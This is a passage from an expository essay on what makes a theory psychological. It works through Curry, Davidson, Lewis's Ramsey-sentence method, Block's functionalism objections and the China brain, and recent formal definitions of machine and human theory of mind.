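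Psychologists often assume that people think of beliefs this way, but Curry finds no experiment that tests the assumption. He cites Bertram Malle's finding that people explain intentional and accidental behaviour differently. If a boy cries out because he feels a pain, they treat the pain as a cause, but if he cries out because he thinks it will bring his mother, they give his reason. Curry also cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people judged whether someone who acted intentionally had caused an outcome. They cared whether the outcome depended on that person, and hardly at all whether there was a physical connection. These experiments are only indirect evidence about beliefs, because the causes in question were people rather than their mental states.

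If Curry is right, a theory can be psychological without positing hidden states that produce behaviour. It would still be more than a list of behaviour rules. An observer who learns that a skater believes the ice is thin can expect the warnings, the wary skating and the shudders together, just as she could expect several effects from thirst. Belief would serve as an intervening variable without being something inside the skater. Dennett similarly says in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that someone can know everything worth knowing about bank balances and have no idea how banks keep track of them.

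On this view, psychology still includes some hidden states. The skater's pattern includes silent thoughts and feelings, which other people can't observe. Folk psychology in the wide sense also includes pains, and even Malle's account treats the boy's pain as an inner cause.

### The reply from causes

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that patterns are not enough to identify the reason someone acted on. Curry illustrates the argument with Patrick, who goes to the fridge for a meal-replacement drink that he believes is both filling and delicious. Either belief would make sense of his walk to the fridge, but this time he goes only because he thinks the drink is filling. Both beliefs fit the pattern of his life, so the pattern doesn't seem to determine which was his reason. Davidson concluded that the reason a person acts on must be the one that helped to produce the action.

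Curry replies that the description "walking to the fridge" leaves out too much. Walking there hungrily and greedily are different actions, even if they look the same, and only the hungry walk belongs to the pattern of someone who thinks the drink is filling. This reply works well when the two walks would have led to different behaviour in other circumstances. If the fridge had contained only a dull but filling loaf, a hungry Patrick would have eaten it and a greedy one might have gone back to the sofa. But Patrick may be both hungry and greedy, and a causal theorist will want to know what makes it true that only his hunger moved him this time. An event inside Patrick, such as a pang of hunger, is a natural answer. Curry thinks Davidson's argument fails, but he grants that such events may produce actions and that Davidson's conclusion could be true.

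People can recognise the pattern in behaviour without knowing what produces it, but causal theorists can also ask what keeps it going. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that common sense already treats behaviour as the end of a chain of unobservable mental events, and that beliefs are real only if the pattern corresponds to structures in the brain. Dennett gives a reason to expect such structures. A brain is finite, yet a person can respond sensibly to an almost unlimited range of new situations, so the brain must have some compact way of representing things that it can extend indefinitely. Human language is the only model of this that anyone has. Dennett thinks this makes inner sentences worth investigating but does not prove that they exist.

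Dennett also argues that a pattern can be a cause. A sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The best way to predict the crowd is to ask what passers-by will believe when they see the sign, and changing its meaning will make more difference than changing the colour of its letters. In Dennett's view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, whether or not it corresponds to a separate part of the brain. The naturalist could look for a causal power in the same way, by letting an animal see that the hawk has gone and checking whether its hiding, huddling and refusal to drink all stop together. If they do, she has good evidence that they depend on one thing, even if she can't say whether that thing is a part of the animal or a pattern in how it lives.

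## Defining mental states by their place in a whole theory

Each condition so far describes one feature of hidden states, but each is also met by something that isn't mental. A car battery has several causes and effects, a thermostat with a dial has two states that combine, and a body clock can be wrong about the time. Perhaps no single feature makes a state mental. On this proposal, a state is mental because of its place in a whole theory, which connects it with other states, what happens to the individual and what the individual does.

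Functionalists, for example, think a state is a pain because of its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. In *What is functionalism?*, Block (1996) compares mental states to carburettors. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an engine is a carburettor, regardless of what it is made of. Mental states are harder to define this way because they affect one another. If pain causes worry, a definition of pain has to mention worry and a definition of worry has to mention pain, which looks circular.

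### Lewis's method

The philosopher David Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the states at once. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) begins with a detective explaining a murder. He says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. His listeners have never heard these names, but they can follow him because he tells them what X, Y and Z did. If they learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that nobody else did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

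The same method works on a theory of pain. This one has three sentences and comes from a toy example of Block's:

1. Skin damage causes pain.
2. Pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch".
3. Worry causes a wrinkled brow.

The names to define are "pain" and "worry", which are like the detective's X, Y and Z. We already understand the other words. The next step is to join the sentences together and replace each mental name with a variable:

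Skin damage causes x, and x causes y and a cry of "ouch", and y causes a wrinkled brow.

This is not yet a claim about anything, because x and y don't stand for particular states. It becomes a claim when we add that such states exist:

∃x ∃y (skin damage causes x & x causes y & x causes "ouch" & y causes a wrinkled brow)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Anyone who accepts it can still predict that a person who burns her hand will cry out and wrinkle her brow. Lewis points out that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary, which here covers damage, cries and brows.

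The last step is to define each state by its role. A person is in pain if there are states x and y related as the formula describes and she is in x. She is worried if there are two such states and she is in y. Neither definition contains the word "pain" or "worry", so the definitions are no longer circular.

If physiologists discover which brain state plays the role of x in human beings, it follows that this state is human pain, just as it followed that X was Plum. A different state might play the role in a Martian or a robot. Lewis doesn't suggest that anyone introduced mental words this way. He calls Sellars's story of Jones a myth, but possibly a good one, in the sense that our words for mental states may mean what they would mean if the story were true.

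Lewis also requires that only one set of states fit the theory. The toy theory probably fails this requirement. Skin damage causes a signal in a nerve, then activity in the spinal cord and then in the brain, and each of these leads to worry and a cry, so any of them could be x. In Lewis's view, "pain" would then name nothing, just as "X" would name nothing if Plum and Green had each done everything the detective described. A longer theory would exclude more candidates. It might add that people notice pain less when something distracts them, which is not true of the nerve's first signal.

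### What the formula leaves out

We can use Lewis's method to identify which state is pain once we have a theory of pain, but not to determine what makes that theory psychological. Lewis thought that theoretical terms in science generally have definitions of this kind, so the method could apply equally well to a theory of light or infection.

Once the names of mental states are removed, nothing in the formula shows that it is about psychological states. Block notes that one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two inner states with the right causes and effects. The machine would satisfy the formula but feel no pain. If we also replace the words for skin, cries and brows, the same pattern fits a burglar alarm.

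| Place in the formula | A person | A burglar alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Skin damage | Broken window |
| x | Pain | Alarm triggered |
| Output of x | "Ouch" | Siren |
| y | Worry | Warning circuit on |
| Output of y | Wrinkled brow | Flashing light |

The detective's story, by contrast, is still about murderers without the names X, Y and Z, because it still describes them conspiring, setting bombs and firing shots. So the words that remain can determine what a theory is about. We might be able to keep a theory psychological by putting some requirement on those words.

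### Perception and action

Functionalists usually describe inputs and outputs in physical terms, rather than requiring them to be perceptions and actions, because they want to define the mental without mental words, and "perception" and "action" are arguably mental words. Block argues that every physical description is either too narrow or too broad.

If a theory's inputs are light and sound reaching the eyes and ears, and its outputs are movements of arms and legs, it excludes intelligent creatures that are shaped like snakes or that communicate by strong magnetic fields. Describing the inputs and outputs as nerve signals would exclude anything without nerves. Block calls this fault chauvinism. The opposite fault, liberalism, is counting too many things as having minds.

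A theory could avoid chauvinism by numbering its inputs and outputs instead of describing them. But then a wealthy sheikh who controlled Bolivia's finances might organize its economy to match his own mind. Flows of credit would serve as inputs and outputs, and quantities such as the balance of payments would change in the same pattern as his beliefs and feelings. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could not have mental states, however much anyone distorted it.

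He also doubts that any physical description could avoid both faults. He imagines someone so badly burned that she can communicate only through her brain waves, thinking an exciting thought for a dot in Morse code and a dull one for a dash. Other people reply by stimulating her brain directly, so her brain has become part of her equipment for receiving and sending messages. Functionalists say that mental states share no physical description because they can occur in so many kinds of thing. If they are right, inputs and outputs share no physical description either.

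Block's dilemma is aimed at an account of which things have minds, but it also affects an account of which theories are psychological. Even if a magnetic creature had no limbs, a traveller who explained its signals by what it wanted and thought would have a psychological theory. An economist who predicts Bolivia's debts from its growth rate has an economic theory, even if the sheikh has made her equations match the ones that describe his mind.

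If we dropped the physical descriptions and simply required perception and action, the naturalist would have to know whether her animals see the morning light or are merely sensitive to it, as they might be if H were a parasite. She would also have to distinguish actions from reflexes. A muscle moves when a pupil narrows in bright light, but the movement is not an action. We usually tell the two apart by asking whether someone moved because of something she wanted or thought, but wants and thoughts are among the states that perception and action were supposed to help identify.

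The requirement would not exclude the switch anyway, because an animal whose switch is on hears a call and answers with two barks, which looks like perception followed by action.

### Most of our platitudes

To build a much larger theory than the toy one, Lewis proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states relate to each other, to what people sense and to what they do. He would include only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. One of his examples is that toothache is a kind of pain. Lewis treats belief as a relation between a person and a proposition, much as temperature relates an object to a number, so the theory doesn't need a separate platitude for each thing someone might believe.

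Some platitudes may be false, so Lewis requires only that most of them hold. Suppose there were ten platitudes and at least eight had to be true. The theory would then be that all the platitudes in at least one of the 45 possible sets of eight are true. With a similar allowance, someone with a paralysed forehead could be in pain according to the toy theory, because only its third sentence would be false of her.

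This suggests that a theory is psychological if it contains most of our platitudes about the mind, though Lewis did not propose this test. Theories of the burglar alarm, the switch and the body clock fail it. A theory of the hive mind could pass if it described the hive mind fully enough. Heinlein's egos, which each occupy many bodies, still have memories and personalities. Most of what we say about people would be true of them, with a few exceptions, such as the platitude that nobody can see what is happening in two distant places at once.

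But the test excludes too much. A two-year-old who explains that her brother is crying because he wants the red cup knows only a few of the platitudes, yet her explanation is already psychological. A psychological theory can also contradict our platitudes. If a people thought that everyone chooses what they want least and that anger makes us generous, their theory would be badly wrong, but it would still seem to be about wanting and anger.

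A follower of Lewis could reply that if a people disagreed with us about nearly everything, we would have no reason to translate a word of theirs as "want". Lewis holds that if common-sense psychology is false enough, none of its terms for mental states names anything. This reply is good when the disagreement is almost total, but a people could reject well over half our platitudes and still keep enough for us to recognise what they were talking about.

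Scientific psychology would be an even narrower standard than the platitudes. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by very different processes, perhaps relying on memory where ours rely on calculation. It would be chauvinist to conclude that Martians don't think or enjoy anything. Lewis's platitudes avoid this conclusion because they don't mention the underlying processes, but they still come from human life. A creature that never worried, slept or felt pain would satisfy fewer of them, even if it had plenty of beliefs and plans.

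### Concepts that combine with belief and desire

In *Folk Psychology*, Morton starts from a few core concepts, belief, desire and emotion, rather than a long list of platitudes. He then includes any concept whose main function is to combine with these to explain and predict what people do. He deliberately leaves the boundary vague.

Stubbornness, for example, meets Morton's definition. It helps explain why a driver who wants to arrive on time and thinks she is lost still won't ask for directions. Concussion can also help explain what someone does, such as a footballer running towards the wrong goal, but doctors use the concept mainly to diagnose and treat injuries. The definition separates thirst from dehydration in the same way. We use "thirst" mainly to explain why someone who thinks there is water in a bottle reaches for it, and "dehydration" mainly to explain the condition of the body.

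If we call a theory psychological when its concepts belong to this family, the two-year-old's theory counts because it includes desire. A theory of the switch doesn't count, because the switch's state doesn't combine with other states. A theory of a hive mind counts if the shared states combine as beliefs and desires do, and a theory of toothache counts because a toothache combines with the thought that a dentist could help.

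This is a better test than the platitudes, but it takes belief, desire and emotion for granted. The naturalist's people have no words for these, so she would need a description of them. Morton supplies one in what he calls the "category theory", the core of folk psychology. He thinks four-year-olds already have most of this theory. It includes "informational" states, which represent the world as a person takes it to be, "target" states, which represent it as the person aims to make it, emotions, and reasoning processes that lead to action. It doesn't specify how people reason, so it allows for wishful thinking as well as logic.

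Morton offers this as a speculation about how people understand each other, not as a test of theories. The naturalist could still use it to look for states of these kinds. She would find two in the thermostat with a dial, whose reading is informational and whose setting is a target. She would do better to compare what the states can be about than to count how many kinds there are. The two-year-old's theory has wants and emotions but perhaps no beliefs, so it has about as many kinds of state as the thermostat. But the child can explain what people do by their wanting cups, broccoli or company, while the thermostat's target is always a temperature.

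### The nation of China

All these tests concern a theory's concepts, and they don't settle whether the thing the theory describes has any experiences. Block's best-known example helps to separate the two questions.

Block imagines an artificial human body with no brain. A table of instructions specifies how a particular person would respond to every input in every inner state. Block gives each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and one instruction from the table. Satellites display a letter, visible to everyone, that stands for the current state. One citizen's job might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 to the body and change the letter to M. For an hour, the nation controls the body just as that person's brain would.

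On a simple version of functionalism, the system has all the mental states that the person would have. Block doubts that it has any, and especially that there is anything it is like to be the system. He grants that a brain doesn't look like something that would have feelings either, but we know that we have both brains and feelings. The body's winces give us no comparable reason to think that the system feels pain, because its designers built the body to copy ours.

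Putnam's clause about swarms would not exclude the system, because some of its parts, such as the artificial body, have no minds. Block considers a revised clause, on which nothing can feel pain if its organisation depends crucially on parts with minds. This would exclude the system, but Block rejects it by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships in formations that behave exactly like atoms. If a traveller ate food made of this matter until it formed most of her body, she would presumably still feel pain. So having parts with minds does not show that a whole lacks a mind.

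Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about the radios sees the artificial body touch a hot stove, cry out and hold its hand under the tap. She explains that it was in pain and thought cold water would help. Her explanation may be false if Block's doubts are justified, but it is still psychological. An engineer with the table could predict the same movements from the letters and the numbered inputs, without mentioning pain or thoughts. The visitor and the engineer would have different theories of the same system, and they could tell which theory was psychological without knowing whether the system was conscious.

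Block also leaves open whether the felt quality of experience is part of psychology's subject matter. He mentions that patients typically report after frontal lobotomies that they still have pains but that the pains no longer bother them. One interpretation is that an ordinary pain has two components, a feeling and a causal role. A theory that described only the role would leave out the feeling, but it could still explain why people with toothache go to the dentist.

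### The space of possible theories

Functionalists could avoid chauvinism about Martians by basing their definitions on a psychology of all creatures with minds. Block calls this "universal psychology" and asks how anyone would decide which creatures it covers. Researchers might begin with those that intuitively seem to have minds, look for laws that apply to most of them, and revise the list accordingly. Geneticists and linguists also started with rough, prescientific ideas of their subjects. Block thinks the resulting psychology might include families of states resembling belief and desire, and would depend partly on which creatures we happened to discover first.

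In September 2026, Chandra and colleagues proposed a similar test for theories rather than creatures. A theory would be a theory of mind if it belonged to Θ, the set of all possible theories of mind. The framework theory of psychology, which they hope to express as a language for building languages like memo, would define Θ, but they do not yet have a concrete definition.

A list of known theories would not settle new cases such as the naturalist's, so the language for building languages has to provide a general rule. One existing tool of this kind is YACC ("Yet Another Compiler Compiler"), which programmers use to specify the grammar of a new language. But YACC would work as well for a language about databases as for one about minds. The tool that defined Θ would have to produce only languages like memo.

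What the tool admits depends on which languages count as enough like memo. This choice raises a version of Block's dilemma about inputs and outputs, but about vocabulary. Requiring every such language to include "wants" and "knows" would exclude theories of minds that work by other kinds of state, while requiring no particular commands would admit the language for databases.

The hive mind would probably belong to Θ. Chandra and colleagues want to model the theories that apes may have and how adults think about an omniscient being, and a set broad enough to include an omniscient being should also include a mind with two bodies.

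The switch is harder to classify. A programmer can probably describe one in memo, but this doesn't make it mental. Any useful theory of mind has to include the objects that people think about. Memo's program for the sweet-box task, for example, has a line for the box as well as one for the friend, though the box has no mind. So the question is whether a language that could describe *only* switches would belong to Θ, which nobody can answer until someone defines the set.

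### Two formal definitions

Two papers from June 2026 formally define what it is to work out another's state of mind. We can ask which theories would qualify as psychological under each definition, though neither was meant to separate psychological theories from other theories.

In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) represent an observer's view of someone else's mind as a graph. Some nodes stand for agents, and others for objects and situations, including situations that aren't real. Arrows between nodes have labels such as "belief", "trust" and "desire". Their main example involves Sam and a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If Sam has only read the label, the observer draws a belief arrow from her to "the bag contains chocolate". If a trusted friend told her beforehand to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, the arrow goes to "the bag contains popcorn".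 If she has never come across the bag, the observer draws no belief arrow, because having no belief is different from having a false one.

Each agent has its own history, an ordered record of what it has encountered. Two agents can have matching beliefs, but each belief has its own arrow, so they can't share a single belief. The hive mind can still count as one agent, because the definition doesn't require an agent to have only one body. The observer could represent both creatures by a single node, with a history that combines what the two have seen.

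The switch also seems to be excluded at first, because being on isn't about anything and its arrow would have nowhere to go. But the formula for the set of arrows, E, is very permissive:

E ⊆ (A ∪ O) × (A ∪ O) × T

Here A is the set of agents, O is the set of objects and situations, and T is an open list of attitudes. An arrow can run from any node to any other node or back to itself. An observer could therefore add "switched on" to T and draw an arrow from an animal to itself, or even draw a desire arrow from the bag to Sam. Only the ordinary meanings of "agent" and "attitude" rule out such arrows.

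Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines the task that a machine would have to perform to understand other agents. It has to learn a function f that gives it a model m of each agent in its surroundings:

f: agents × environments → models

m: environments → insights

An insight might be the agent's intention, its emotional state or what it will do next. To keep the definition general, Cuzzolin makes no assumptions about what an insight is.

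The switch passes easily. A model could take a cold night as its input and give "the animal will answer calls with two barks" as its insight. A doctor's theory would pass too, since a patient is an agent and "she has caught an infection" could be an insight about her. In a second version of the definition, f assigns a model to a whole class of agents. Two creatures governed by one H could form such a class, so the hive mind passes as well. (Members of a class need not share a state. Two alarm clocks of the same make fit one model but can show different times.)

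Cuzzolin also lists eight principles that might narrow the definition. For example, the machine should keep learning throughout its life, use its own thinking as a first model of unfamiliar agents, look for evidence when it is unsure, and handle thoughts about thoughts. The last principle would exclude the doctor's theory of infection, but also a two-year-old's theory of wanting. The others mostly concern how an observer should learn, and a doctor could follow several of them while studying infections.

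### Recognising kinds of mind

People seem able to recognise different kinds of mind without a definition. In *Mental inference* (2020), Burger and Jara-Ettinger note that we understand the minds of newborn babies, pets and wild animals differently, and ask how we work out which kind of mind something has. They showed people short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's moving shapes and asked them to infer what each agent's mind represented. After only a few seconds, people could accurately infer the agents' mental capacities.

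Burger and Jara-Ettinger explain this by Bayesian inference. Each kind of mind corresponds to a model of how an agent would behave, and the observer compares how well the models account for what she has seen. Suppose a dot in a maze comes to four forks and each time takes the branch that leads to some food behind a wall. If the dot moves at random, the probability of this is 0.5⁴, or 0.06. If it only follows food it can see, the probability is the same, because the wall hides the food. If it remembers where the food is and chooses correctly nine times in ten, the probability is 0.66. An observer who began with no preference among these three possibilities should now be 84 per cent sure that the dot has a memory. (These figures are only an illustration.)

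The observer compares whole models, each of which connects what an agent can perceive and remember with what it does, rather than looking for one feature that all minds share. This fits the idea that mental states are defined by their place in a theory. But Burger and Jara-Ettinger asked people what was in an agent's mind, so their experiment is about how people choose among kinds of mind. It doesn't show how people would decide whether a theory was about minds at all.

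The naturalist could also compare whole models. One might posit a parasite that makes her animals avoid light, and another a state that rises after a hawk attack and affects what an animal does in combination with its thirst, where it last saw the hawk and which paths it knows. If the second model did much better, a reader who knew the word "fear" could reverse Lewis's method by replacing H with that word throughout the notebook. The reader would already accept most of the resulting sentences as descriptions of frightened animals.
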